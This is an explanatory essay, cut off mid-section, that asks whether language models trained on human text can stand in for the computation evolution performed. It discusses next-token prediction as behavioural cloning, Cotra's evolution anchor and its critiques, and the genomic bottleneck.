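# Can learning from human text replace the computation of evolution on the way to human-level AI?

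## Evolution, lifetime learning and imitation: the background

Humans start learning with brains that natural selection has been shaping since the first nervous systems appeared, more than half a billion years ago, whereas artificial neural networks, the programs behind nearly all of today's AI, start with random numbers. For such a network to do the full range of intellectual work that people do (the usual loose meaning of "human-level AI"), something has to make up for its lack of evolutionary history.

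Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from human writing. They learn to predict text piece by piece, and in doing so acquire grammar, facts and many habits of reasoning. Researchers disagree about how much of evolution's computation this replaces. The answer matters for forecasts because repeating evolution's full search would take far more computation than any existing machine can supply, while a method that starts from the results of that search might need only as much as a large company can buy.

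### Two loops of learning

Two processes produce an adult animal's abilities. Natural selection changes the genome over many generations, and experience changes the animal's brain within its lifetime. Selection is called the outer loop and learning the inner loop, because a genome is tested only through the life of an animal that carries it, so each step of the outer loop includes a full run of the inner one.

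A zebra foal runs after its mother within minutes of birth. That leaves almost no time for learning, so the outer loop must have supplied the skill. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave this example in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A child who learns the word "zebra" from a picture book uses the inner loop, but the outer loop prepared the child's brain to learn words.

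In AI, the inner loop is a training run, during which a fixed rule adjusts the network's weights. In the outer loop, researchers try out network designs and learning rules and keep the successful ones for the next run. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that people were directing this search and that nobody had yet turned it into an algorithm.

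The analogy between biology and AI is inexact, though, because training a language model can be compared to either evolution or lifetime learning. A trained model can learn a new task from its prompt without any change to the network, an ability called in-context learning. In the conversation with Karpathy, Patel compared in-context learning to what a person learns in a lifetime, which makes training the counterpart of evolution. On the other reading, training corresponds to a very long lifetime. Much of the later disagreement seems to come from writers using different readings.

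### Parameters, tokens and computation

The random numbers at the start are the network's parameters, adjustable values that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Training presents an example, compares the network's output with the right answer, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make the right answer more likely. A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, units that average a little less than one English word. In pretraining, the first and largest phase of its training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of mostly human-written text.

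The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation such as an addition or a multiplication. (FLOP/s is a rate, operations per second.) For scale, Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, and one version has 70 billion parameters, according to figures Patel cites. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections, so training that version took roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

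In reinforcement learning, unlike pretraining, the learner acts, receives a reward that depends on the result, and shifts towards actions that earn more. It needs no demonstrations, but it must sometimes succeed, or there is nothing to reinforce. Karpathy ran into this problem in OpenAI's early years, when he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An agent trained from scratch presses keys more or less at random and almost never earns a reward, so it uses up computation without learning. Developers now build such agents on top of a language model, which has already learned something about what web pages are for. Animals face the problem less severely, since a foal, for example, does not have to discover through random movements that its legs are for standing on.

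### Next-token prediction as behavioural cloning

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns from demonstrations and sees no reward. The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which uses a record of what a demonstrator did in each situation to train the system to predict the action from the situation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) lists self-driving research from 1988 among the classic uses of imitation. In that research, the situation is the view of the road and the action is the driver's steering.

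*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents the method as ordinary supervised learning plus an assumption that the expert acts optimally. Foster and colleagues drop that assumption and let the demonstrator behave well or badly. Their framing suits text better, because a crawl of the internet contains both good and bad arguments, and the training objective rewards copying either accurately.

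Write s for a situation, a for the action that the demonstrator took in it, and π(a | s) for the probability that the system gives to that action. The simplest version of behavioural cloning counts the moments at which the system would have acted differently from the demonstrator. The version in wide practical use looks for the parameters that make

Σ log π(a | s)

as large as possible, where the sum runs over every recorded moment. Now let the situation be the text so far and the action be the next token. The formula stays exactly as it was, and it is the objective of pretraining.

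If the training text reads "Water boils at 100 degrees" and the model gives "degrees" a probability of 0.5 after "100", that prediction adds log 0.5, about −0.69, to the sum of log probabilities. Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, the same prediction adds about −0.11. Since logarithms turn products into sums, the total over a document is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the whole document. Pretraining therefore tries to make the text people wrote as probable as possible under the network.

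*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) formally states that next-token prediction is a special case of behavioural cloning. It is a special case because the next situation is always the old text with one token added, whereas in driving the next view depends on traffic and weather as well as on the driver. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise treats behavioural cloning as the counterpart of next-token prediction in sequential decision-making. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a critic of language models, made the same point in Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, saying that the models learn from "here's a situation, and here's what a person did".

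The two methods share a formula, so they also share theory. Rohatgi and colleagues consider any score between 0 and 1 for the quality of a piece of text, such as whether a proof is correct. They show that the imitator's average score can fall below the demonstrators' average by at most the distance between the two distributions of text. If the network can represent the demonstrators' behaviour, that distance shrinks to zero with enough data. The bound does not guarantee that the imitator will do better than the people who wrote the text.

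The proviso matters because a cloned driver that drifts slightly off course sees views of the road that no expert recorded, handles them worse, and drifts further. A language model can go wrong similarly when its own earlier mistakes become part of the text it is continuing. Foster and colleagues proved that, with the logarithmic objective, errors need not grow with the length of the task if the network can represent the demonstrator. A model of everything on the internet realistically cannot. Rohatgi and colleagues showed that, in this case, the gap between what next-token prediction learns and the best the network could have learned can grow at least in proportion to length. Switching to another objective that sums token-by-token losses does not help.

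There is one difference between copying the behaviour and copying the person: the text records what people wrote and leaves out the thinking behind it. A mathematician may spend a week between the fourth line of a proof and the fifth, and on the page the two lines are neighbours. In symbols, let m stand for whatever was in the writer's mind. The person chose each word according to π(a | s, m), but m is missing from the record, so the best a model can learn from the text alone is an average over all the states of mind that might have gone with it:

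π(a | s) = Σ P(m | s) π(a | s, m), summed over m.

Some writing, such as worked solutions and long forum arguments, does set out the writer's reasoning, but only the parts the writer chose to put down. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) describes an attempt to restore the thinking that records of behaviour leave out. Its system, MIMIC, learns actions from the situation together with a line of inner speech. Recorded demonstrations contain no such line, so an off-the-shelf model that handles both images and text helps supply one. The work concerns agents that act alongside people and isn't evidence about language models, but it shows what a fuller record of behaviour would have to include.

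### How the question took shape

Lake and colleagues, four cognitive scientists, raised the comparison with evolution in 2016 while answering an objection. They had complained that neural networks learn slowly. One system had needed about 924 hours of play on each Atari video game, while people pick up the basics in minutes. Critics called this unfair because people start with years of other experience. Lake and colleagues report that some advocates of deep learning also counted evolution as experience, so giving a network the equivalent would take a "truly immense" phase of pretraining, a term that did not yet mean training on internet text.

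Lake and colleagues accepted that people have a richer starting point than neural networks. They doubted that a network with a fixed design could reach that starting point through small adjustments to its parameters, however much data it had. They argued that evolution had explored different structures as well as different parameter settings within one structure, and that a machine search over structures might be as slow as evolution and as full of dead ends. They suggested building in some of what infants already know about objects and other minds.

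Lake and colleagues published their paper a year before the transformer, the network design behind current language models, was introduced. Their remark that neural networks were far from human language abilities no longer holds. Transformers learned language through the kind of small adjustments that Lake and colleagues thought might not suffice. This is only partial evidence against their doubt, because human researchers found the design and human writers supplied the data.

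In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, used several comparisons with biology to estimate the computation needed for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world as a whole. Under the lifetime anchor, training takes about as much computation as one person's brain performs while they grow up. Under the evolution anchor, it takes as much as all nervous systems performed over evolution, about 10^41 FLOP, which is roughly 10^16 times the computation of the Llama 3 run. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of the report for lay readers, Holden Karnofsky calls the evolution analysis "very conservative" because, he argues, machine learning can make much faster progress than natural selection.

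By 2025 language models were good enough to change the argument. In his interview Sutton denied that imitation gives a model a sound prior (the assumptions a learner brings to a task before seeing its data). A few weeks later, Karpathy described pretraining as a "crappy evolution" that is at least feasible. In 2026 the dispute moved to sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to reach a given skill level. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) questioned whether models had become much more sample-efficient in recent years. Others replied that people learn from so little data because evolution had already done the learning that makes this possible.

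### Three claims that writers often run together

The strongest claim is that human-level AI will take about as much computation as evolving brains did. Few people believe it. It is one of several hypotheses in Cotra's report, and forecasters use it mainly as a high estimate, an amount of computation with which even a crude method ought to work.

A weaker claim is that some of evolution's search must be redone, because evolution found things that present networks lack, perhaps a better learning rule or an early grasp of objects and causes. Lake and colleagues come closest to this view. The claim doesn't settle how much work this would take, since a few researchers with a good idea might find what is missing, or an automated search might have to run for a very long time.

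The third claim is that text makes most of the search unnecessary. Human writing comes from brains that evolution has already built and from the culture those brains produced, so a model that learns from it starts from the results without repeating the process. Karpathy leans toward this view, but Patel objected that evolution gave humans a way of learning, whereas text provides knowledge.

Evidence that human-level AI does not require repeating all of evolution's computation does not show that learning from text can replace it. If machine learning is simply faster than natural selection, as Karnofsky holds, the evolution anchor would be too high even if writing had never existed. Even if learning from text succeeds, some of evolution's search may still be needed. Text might replace nine-tenths of what evolution did but omit the ability to learn a new trade from a few weeks' practice. The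 computation needed for human-level AI would then depend almost entirely on how hard that ability is to find.

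## How much computation evolution performed, and what the figure shows

The 10^41 FLOP behind the evolution anchor is the product of two rough guesses, one for how long animals have had nervous systems and one for how much computation all those nervous systems did in an average second. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, gave the derivation about three pages and wrote that she had spent less time on this hypothesis than on her others. (TAI stands for transformative AI.)

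### From worms to 10^41

Nearly all animals have neurons, so Cotra dates the first nervous systems to when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. She rounds this to 10^16 seconds. Later in the calculation she refers to a billion years, but the difference hardly matters because 600 million years is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds and a billion years is 3.2 × 10^16.

For the computation per second she turns to nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms. Somewhere between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive at any moment. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, the connections between neurons, and Cotra credits each worm with 10,000 FLOP/s, a little over one operation per synapse per second. The rest is multiplication:

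10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^25 FLOP/s

10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

The estimate uses modern nematodes as a stand-in for the small animals we descend from. It assumes that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode and belonged to a population about as large as that of nematodes today.

The figure for evolution leaves out large brains, but adding human brains would barely change it. By Cotra's estimate, a human brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, as much as a hundred billion nematodes. Seven billion people together perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, not far short of all the nematodes, but there have been billions of people for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary time. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, put the human population before farming at under ten million, which at the same rate per brain makes at most 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth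 of the nematodes' total. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, or 10^13 seconds, so all human thought before farming comes to about 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of the figure for evolution as a whole.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's report, agrees that the computation performed by other animals is negligible compared with that of nematodes. However, it gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, while Cotra's report gives 10^41.

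### How far the inputs can move

Uncertainty about the number of nematodes shifts the total by a factor of ten either way, to 10^40 or 10^42. Counting insects could change it more. Shulman and Bostrom start from 10^19 insects and, deliberately aiming high, give each one 10^5 neurons, as many as a fruit fly. They add a factor of ten for all other animals and reach 10^25 neurons alive at once. The nematodes, with about 300 neurons each, have 3 × 10^23 in all. If all neurons computed at the nematodes' rate, the larger count would raise Cotra's total to about 3 × 10^42.

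The computation in a single neuron is much harder to estimate, because it depends on how much of the cell's behaviour a simulation has to reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom give about 1,000 FLOP/s for a very simple model of a neuron and 1.2 million for one that follows the electrical currents across its membrane. More detailed models need another thousand to ten thousand times as much computation, while models that treat groups of neurons together can use a hundred to a thousand times less than the simple one.

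Their result, 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, is the speed a computer would need to get through a billion years of evolution in one year, so it can't be compared directly with Cotra's total. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, which puts the totals between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP. The bottom of the range seems too low for the inputs they list. Their least demanding models need at least 1 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives a rate of 10^34 FLOP/s and a total of about 3 × 10^41 FLOP, close to Cotra's.

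### A check from energy

Another estimate of the total starts from sunlight instead of animals. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* describes an argument by Ege Erdil that treats Earth as a computer with an energy budget of 4 × 10^24 joules a year. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so the budget limits how many bits anything on Earth could have erased. Erdil then makes rough reductions to this limit because a FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, real physical systems use far more than the minimum energy, and most sunlight contributes nothing to evolution. He arrives at 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

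Ahuja and Schmidt, who worked on the problem part-time for two months, replaced the physical minimum with the energy a person uses per FLOP. Counting all the food a person eats gives a ceiling of 2 × 10^40 FLOP for evolution, and counting only the brain's share gives 6 × 10^40. They call these ceilings because the average joule reaching Earth surely supported less computation than the average joule in a human body. Their best guesses are much lower, about 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37 FLOP respectively.

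Both ceilings fall just below Cotra's number, but this is weaker support than it seems. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so at 10^15 FLOP/s it performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. At that rate, all the energy Earth takes in over a billion years would power about 2 × 10^47 FLOP. Getting down to about 10^40 FLOP requires assuming that brains compute much less than Cotra thinks, that only about a ten-millionth of the energy went into processing information, or some mixture of the two. These are judgements about biology that physics does little to constrain.

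### The cost of a world to evolve in

Cotra counts the computation that neurons perform but leaves out the surroundings they respond to. Natural selection acted in a world that already existed, but Nuño Sempere objects in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that a simulation would have to compute those surroundings as well. For example, a computer running AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, has to keep track of the board as well as the network.

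Sempere does not say how large the error is. He estimates that the computer game Minecraft needs around 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, while a planet with a realistic atmosphere might be too much for any existing supercomputer to simulate. Misha Yagudin, who reviewed his post, pointed out that an extra 10% would be lost in rounding but that a factor of 10^10 would be "a disaster". Ahuja and Schmidt calculated the computation needed to run each for a billion years. Minecraft adds about 5 × 10^27 FLOP and a simulated atmosphere at least 4 × 10^29, both negligible compared with 10^41. But one copy of Minecraft renders a small patch of ground for one player, which takes far less computation than providing realistic sensations to 10^21 animals.

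A more careful reply is that if the neurons take 10^25 FLOP/s, simulating their surroundings could take another 4 × 10^24 without changing the order of magnitude. Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so each plot of ten metres by ten would get nearly 10^12 FLOP/s, roughly the output of a good graphics card. That is probably enough for the physics a large animal would notice. It is far too little for nematodes, because dividing the same computation among 10^21 worms leaves each with 4,000 FLOP/s. Giving each worm 10^11 FLOP/s, the output of a weak graphics card, would raise the total to 10^48 FLOP. Whether the objection matters therefore depends on how detailed a world the smallest animals need, since they dominate Cotra's count.

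At the far extreme, a blogger writing as Meandering Moose proposed simulating life molecule by molecule. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, the blogger multiplied 10^10 people by 10^28 atoms each, then by a million to account for the rest of nature. At one FLOP per atom per second for 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^60 FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial world that rewarded abstract reasoning would be a better place to evolve intelligence than a close copy of nature, and that testing an animal's competence could take far less computation than simulating its brain through a whole life.

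They may well be right, but we know only that evolution worked in the real world, not that it would work in one that takes less computation to simulate. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to specify the least detailed world that could still produce intelligence. They gave up partly because the answer would have depended on speculation about what might suffice, whereas the anchor was meant to be based on the computation evolution actually took.

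Language models avoid most of this computation because recorded text takes the place of an environment, and reading it in takes almost none compared with running the model. But text does not react, so a model in pretraining cannot push something and see what happens, as an animal can. It learns only from the results of what people tried.

### Beside a lifetime and a training run

The lifetime anchor uses the same figure for the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s. Cotra assumes a person takes a billion seconds, about 32 years, to grow from infancy to peak productivity. This gives 10^24 FLOP, 10^17 times less than the evolution anchor.

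Training runs have already exceeded the lifetime figure. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks such runs, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. In September 2025 it estimated about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest published estimates. The table shows how long evolving animals would take to perform these amounts of computation at Cotra's estimated rate of 10^25 FLOP/s.

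| | Computation (FLOP) | Equivalent time in evolution |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing program (2019) | 10^23 | a hundredth of a second |
| One human brain to age 32 | 10^24 | a tenth of a second |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 6 × 10^24 | under a second |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 seconds |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 50 seconds |
| All nervous systems over evolution | 10^41 | 10^16 seconds |

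If a FLOP of training achieved as much as a FLOP of evolution, GPT-4 should be about as intelligent as whatever nematodes could evolve in two seconds. Ahuja and Schmidt mention this as a reason to distrust the whole framework. A milder conclusion is that a FLOP of training achieves far more than a FLOP of evolution, at least for the skills that models now have. Part of the reason may be that the models learn from human writing, but AlphaStar, which was built to play a computer game, also did far better than its row in the table suggests.

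The lifetime figure is misleading in the opposite direction, because it leaves out what evolution did to prepare the child's brain. Cotra gave the lifetime hypothesis only a 5% weight. Even assuming it was correct, her median estimate of the computation required was 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the lifetime figure. This was partly because babies may be born with some grasp of faces, objects and language that a network would have to learn. She also noted that existing models needed far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. Grok 4's estimated total training compute is half of her median.

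### Why Cotra treats the figure as close to an upper bound

Cotra thought it about 90% likely that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. That 90% includes the 10% weight she gave the evolution anchor, which is her probability that the requirement is near evolution's total, and the 80% she put on hypotheses that require less computation. The remaining 10% is for requirements greater than evolution's total. She could see someone defending 25% for that possibility but not 50%.

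One of her arguments is the comparison with AlphaStar. Programs had learned to recognise objects and control movement with a minute fraction of the computation that natural selection used to develop those abilities over hundreds of millions of years. She also points to obvious waste in evolution. The size of a wild population depends on how many animals the habitat can feed, not on what would save computation. Survival is also a noisy test, since a clever animal can die in a flood. Finally, 10^41 was nearly twenty orders of magnitude beyond what anyone could afford in 2020. It would be enough to train a model a hundred million times larger than the largest of the day, with a great deal of extra data, and she doubted that even experts could be confident such a run would fail.

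Despite this waste, Cotra did not lower the central figure. She may also have counted too little, since simulating the DNA of very simple animals might take more computation than simulating their few neurons, and she calls leaving the number alone an "easy fudge" to make up for this. Lowering it would also have put the evolution anchor below one of her estimates for ordinary neural networks, about 10^38 FLOP for training on tasks that last months or years. That would have been odd, because anyone who favours the evolution anchor presumably thinks our training methods are worse than such an estimate assumes. So 10^41 is a raw count of past computation, not Cotra's best guess at how much a well-run artificial evolution would need.

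### Earth may have been lucky

The count also comes from a single planet, Earth, which is not a random sample. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, a smooth path leads from simple nervous systems to human intelligence, and most planets with life follow it. In the other, only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces human-level intelligence. In both cases, observers would find that evolution had succeeded on their own planet, because they could not exist otherwise. Evolution's success on Earth is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems about how hard the task was.

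This weakens the upper bound. If evolution produces human-level intelligence on one planet in a million, an engineer who repeats Earth's search should expect to run it about a million times, and the expected computation rises from 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP. If the odds are one in 10^1000, Earth's total is useless for estimating how much computation the engineer would need.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for the effect. Under the self-indication assumption, your own existence counts as evidence for theories on which more observers exist. This favours worlds where intelligence evolves easily, but it requires almost no evidence from the history of life, and Shulman and Bostrom expect some readers to object to that. Under the self-sampling assumption, you instead reason as if you were randomly drawn from the observers who actually exist, so the argument has to depend on evidence from biology.

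Other intelligent animals provide some of that evidence, because we could have existed and asked the question even if octopuses had turned out stupid. Shulman notes in a set of slides that octopuses, crows and elephants all became intelligent after their lines split from a common ancestor something like a flatworm. One explanation is that intelligence evolves easily once nervous systems exist. Another is that the ancestor happened, by luck, to have a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. A third is that the luck came later, in the step from crow or chimpanzee to human. The evidence from these animals rules out a stroke of luck between the flatworm and the crow, but it is consistent with all three explanations.

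If evolution needed luck to produce intelligence, how much that matters for building AI depends on which step needed it. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (Hannun, 2021) cites the biochemist Nick Lane's argument that complex cells came from a very improbable merger of two simpler organisms. Even if that merger happened only once in the galaxy, programmers could ignore it because they don't need cells. Luck in the design of the first brains would matter, because that design is what they would be trying to reproduce.

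Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil estimated the correction at no more than six orders of magnitude. He combined Robin Hanson's model of how often expanding civilisations arise, in which life passes about six very unlikely steps, with the point that a million short searches are worth less than one search a million times as long. He also argues that the correction could be zero, because the abilities peculiar to human intelligence seem to have appeared within the last ten million years, whereas Hanson's model puts the last unlikely step roughly 300 million years ago. Both arguments depend heavily on Hanson's model, which is speculative. Shulman and Bostrom conclude more modestly that the evolutionary record is consistent with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve but excludes many of the particular ways in which that could be true, so evolution's success should still make us somewhat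 more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

### The case for redoing the search

Lifetime learning takes a few years and evolution took nearly four billion, about 10^9 times as long. Hannun argues from this that researchers put too little into the outer loop, which corresponds to evolution. He concedes that a year of learning may achieve far more than a year of natural selection, so the ratio doesn't directly measure how much each contributes. He still thinks intelligence is too complicated to design by hand, and that people who choose a network's structure are likely to rule out something important without knowing it.

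He sets out the choice as a scale of starting points. The most permissive is a simulated world with simple rules, in which even self-copying has to emerge. Further along, the designer supplies organisms, a way of reproducing and a test of fitness, and may or may not let these evolve in turn. Ordinary machine learning is at the other end, with people choosing the network, the objective and the learning rule. For each starting point S, let A(S) be the size of the assumptions it builds in and T(S) the computation time it needs to reach intelligence. Hannun looks for the S that minimises

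A(S) + T(S)

An assumption, on his definition, is any choice that shrinks the space the search can reach. Nobody knows how to measure either term, so the formula doesn't produce an estimate. It does show why rerunning evolution with much less computation is difficult, since most ways of saving computation are also assumptions. A smaller population, a simpler body or a shorter life reduces the computation needed, but also removes variations that natural selection could have acted on. Evolution searched over learning rules, body plans, patterns of growth, ways of living together, and even how mutations take effect. A search that keeps all these dimensions still needs close to 10^41 FLOP. Dropping most of them may make the search feasible, but may also remove something that human-level intelligence requires.

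The usual answer is that evolution is a blind and wasteful search, and Shulman and Bostrom make the most specific case for this. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence and often worked against it, since large brains use a lot of energy and take a long time to mature. Evolution kept producing mutations that had always been fatal, and it had no way to use similarities between the effects of different mutations to improve the search. Much of the selection was for traits they regard as unrelated to intelligence, such as those involved in the continuing contest between parasites and immune systems.

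Some of this computation, like the fatal mutations, was plainly wasted, but it is less clear whether the contests between species were. Hannun lists arms races, such as those between predators and prey, among the possible reasons organisms became more complex. He also suggests that noncoding DNA may have let mutation produce new sequences without harming the organism. A designer who removed parasites, predators and spare DNA to save computation might be removing what drove the process. We can't tell from the record which parts were dispensable, because it has no example of evolution without them.

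So far, shortcuts have worked better than imitating evolution. Hannun admits that by 2021 evolutionary algorithms had contributed little to the best machine learning systems and that human designers usually did better. He also gives the example of flight, which evolved four separate times but which engineers achieved by understanding aerodynamics, without an evolutionary process. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI has advanced since Hannun wrote through much larger computations and steadily better algorithms, with no change of paradigm.

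This is good evidence that many human skills don't require repeating evolution. It is weaker evidence about learning new things from few examples, the ability Cotra had in mind when she framed the anchor. A system can get better at thousands of tasks by training on each one and still be slow to learn a new one.

The amount of search an engineer could save is therefore still a guess. Shulman and Bostrom write that, for all anyone knows, the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Cutting Cotra's total by 5 orders of magnitude leaves 10^36 FLOP, about two billion times the estimate for Grok 4. Cutting it by 10 leaves 10^31 FLOP, about twenty thousand times the Grok 4 estimate, which is out of reach today but conceivable within a few decades. Cutting it by 25 would let a laptop finish the job in an afternoon. No one has managed that, so savings that large are either impossible or require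 an idea that nobody has had.

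## What evolution passed on through the genome

Text can replace evolution's work only where it supplies what evolution produced, and most of what evolution gives a newborn brain comes through the genome. The genome is far too small to contain a finished brain, but it could contain a compressed set of starting weights, a general learning algorithm, or a set of rewards that steer learning. Researchers defend each of these possibilities, and text is a much better substitute for some than for others.

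### Too small to list the connections

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each has four possibilities and takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds at most 6 × 10^9 bits, or about 750 megabytes. *Lost in translation*, a paper on how far people can share the same brain wiring, compares this with the capacity of an old compact disc. Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, gives 3 gigabytes, the size at one byte per base pair, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

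For the brain, Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, counts 10^11 neurons with about 1,000 synapses each. To record a synapse, the genome would have to name the neuron at the other end, and picking one neuron out of 10^11 takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits:

10^14 synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Even at one bit per synapse, the total would be about 17,000 times the genome's capacity. Both comparisons understate the gap, because they assume that every base pair is used only to specify the brain.

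The nematode *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of every possible connection between them has about 91,000 entries. Its genome can hold about 2 × 10^8 bits, enough to list the wiring directly, as Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. Nematodes, which dominate Cotra's count of evolution's computation, could therefore inherit their brains connection by connection. The human genome is about thirty times as long, but it is still too small to list the connections in a human brain.

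A large brain has to grow from rules instead. The short rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. So the genome's size limits how many independent facts about the brain it can contain, but not how elaborate the brain can be.

Zador calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck and suspects it helps. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as long as ours, so ours could have been much larger. A small genome can't store the details of one environment, and Zador argues that this favours general wiring rules that work in many environments.

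### Compressed starting weights

The newborn zebra from Patel's interview with Karpathy must be born with most of the circuit for running, which suggests inherited weights. Zador concludes from such cases that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and that cleverer learning algorithms would not explain it. For example, spiders can hunt from birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a pup raised by another species still digs like its biological parents.

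He also argues that natural selection can favor innate ability over learning. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while a competitor starts at 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. If the adults are equally good, the first species outcompetes the second, because more of its young survive and they breed sooner. Learning is an advantage when it leads to better adult performance, or when the world changes too fast for selection to keep up. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees but would have to learn where the local groves are.

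Animals often inherit a general ability or preference and learn the details from experience. Young rats form a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest, but its contents depend on the place. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them, and then learn to tell individuals apart. Zador suggests that humans may similarly inherit circuits that help them quickly learn the grammar and vocabulary of any particular language.

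If evolution mainly supplied starting weights, pretraining is the right kind of substitute, since it also produces weights that later learning can start from. In *Rethinking supervised learning*, Hernandez-Garcia (2020) compares evolution to a pre-trained model and says that training a network from scratch may be more like simulating evolution than like an adult learning a new concept. Zador similarly suggests that supervised learning could just as well be called "supervised evolution".

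The genome and human text would still contain different information. Text describes walking but contains almost nothing about the signals that move the legs, or about the inherited instructions that let a deer mouse dig its burrow. Whether this matters depends on how much intellectual work relies on such older abilities. Zador thought it relied on them heavily. He proposed mouse-level intelligence as the next goal for AI and expected the step from mouse to human to be comparatively small. Language models have instead learned to write and reason without first mastering perception and movement, which he regarded as the foundation. Either text supplies enough of what perception and movement contribute to these skills, or the skills depend on them less than he thought.

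Patel objects that the genome has no room for pretrained weights, because the largest models take up terabytes. That rules out an uncompressed copy, but the genome could still hold a compressed one if a short set of rules can generate weights that already work.

### Growing a large network from a small one

Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested whether such rules exist. They used a small network as the genome and a large one as the brain. Each neuron in the large network has a label made of ones and zeros. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair sets all the connections in the large network, so only the small network has to be inherited.

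They wanted a genome G that does well on two counts at once, which they wrote as minimising

J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

E₀ is the large network's error before any training of its own, H is the amount of information in the genome, and γ sets the penalty for a larger genome. In practice, the researchers fixed the size of the small network and looked for the lowest error.

To find a good genome, they alternated between training the large network briefly on its task and adjusting the small network to reproduce the improved weights as closely as possible. The large network then started the next round from the small network's approximation.

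The first task was recognising handwritten digits. The large network had 636,010 parameters and the small networks that generated its weights had 1,973, a 322-fold compression. The large network got 94% of digits right with no further training, compared with 98% after ordinary training and 10% by chance. With 1,038-fold compression, it got 79%. Shuffling the generated weights reduced accuracy to chance, so the genome had captured more than the typical size of a weight.

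Colour photographs of objects such as cats and aeroplanes were harder. At 92-fold compression, the network started at 76% accuracy, against 89% for a fully trained network. In the video game BeamRider, performance stayed close to the trained level up to about 3,500-fold compression. But ordinary training only doubled the score in that game, so there was less ability to preserve than in digit recognition.

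These results show that a small genome can encode a network's weights, but they have shown this only for small tasks. For the human brain, the weights would have to be compressed by a factor of several hundred thousand, and nobody has shown that a network with human abilities is regular enough to be compressed that much. Shuvaev and colleagues give one reason for optimism, which is that the smallest possible genome in their scheme grows with the logarithm of the number of neurons, since doubling the neurons adds only one binary digit to each label.

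The experiments also show that an inherited skill doesn't automatically bring an ability to learn quickly, which is the human ability that AI researchers most want to explain. On the photographs, networks grown from a genome began at a higher level but, to the team's surprise, then improved at the same rate as networks that had started from random weights and reached that level by training.

Some general structure of images survived compression and helped networks learn new tasks, but inherited structure specific to one task got in the way. When a network moved from the photographs to pictures of house numbers, the compressed version helped as much as the full set of weights, with 92 times fewer numbers carried over. A network that received only its first layer through the genome reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 when that layer was copied directly. But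 a genome trained on digits slightly slowed the learning of clothing, as if the network first had to unlearn the digits.

### A general learning algorithm

Patel thinks evolution found the right settings for learning, and that the equivalent of training a model's parameters happens within each lifetime. On this view, a child's brain starts with little knowledge but is very good at learning.

The main biological evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Zador notes that the wiring of the visual cortex is quite similar to that of the auditory cortex, and that neuroscientists have long speculated that the whole cortex repeats one basic circuit. A single design that handles both sight and hearing looks like a general learner and would take little space in a genome. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher who expects a brain-like algorithm to need far less computation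 than present methods, also includes the uniformity of the cortex among his premises.

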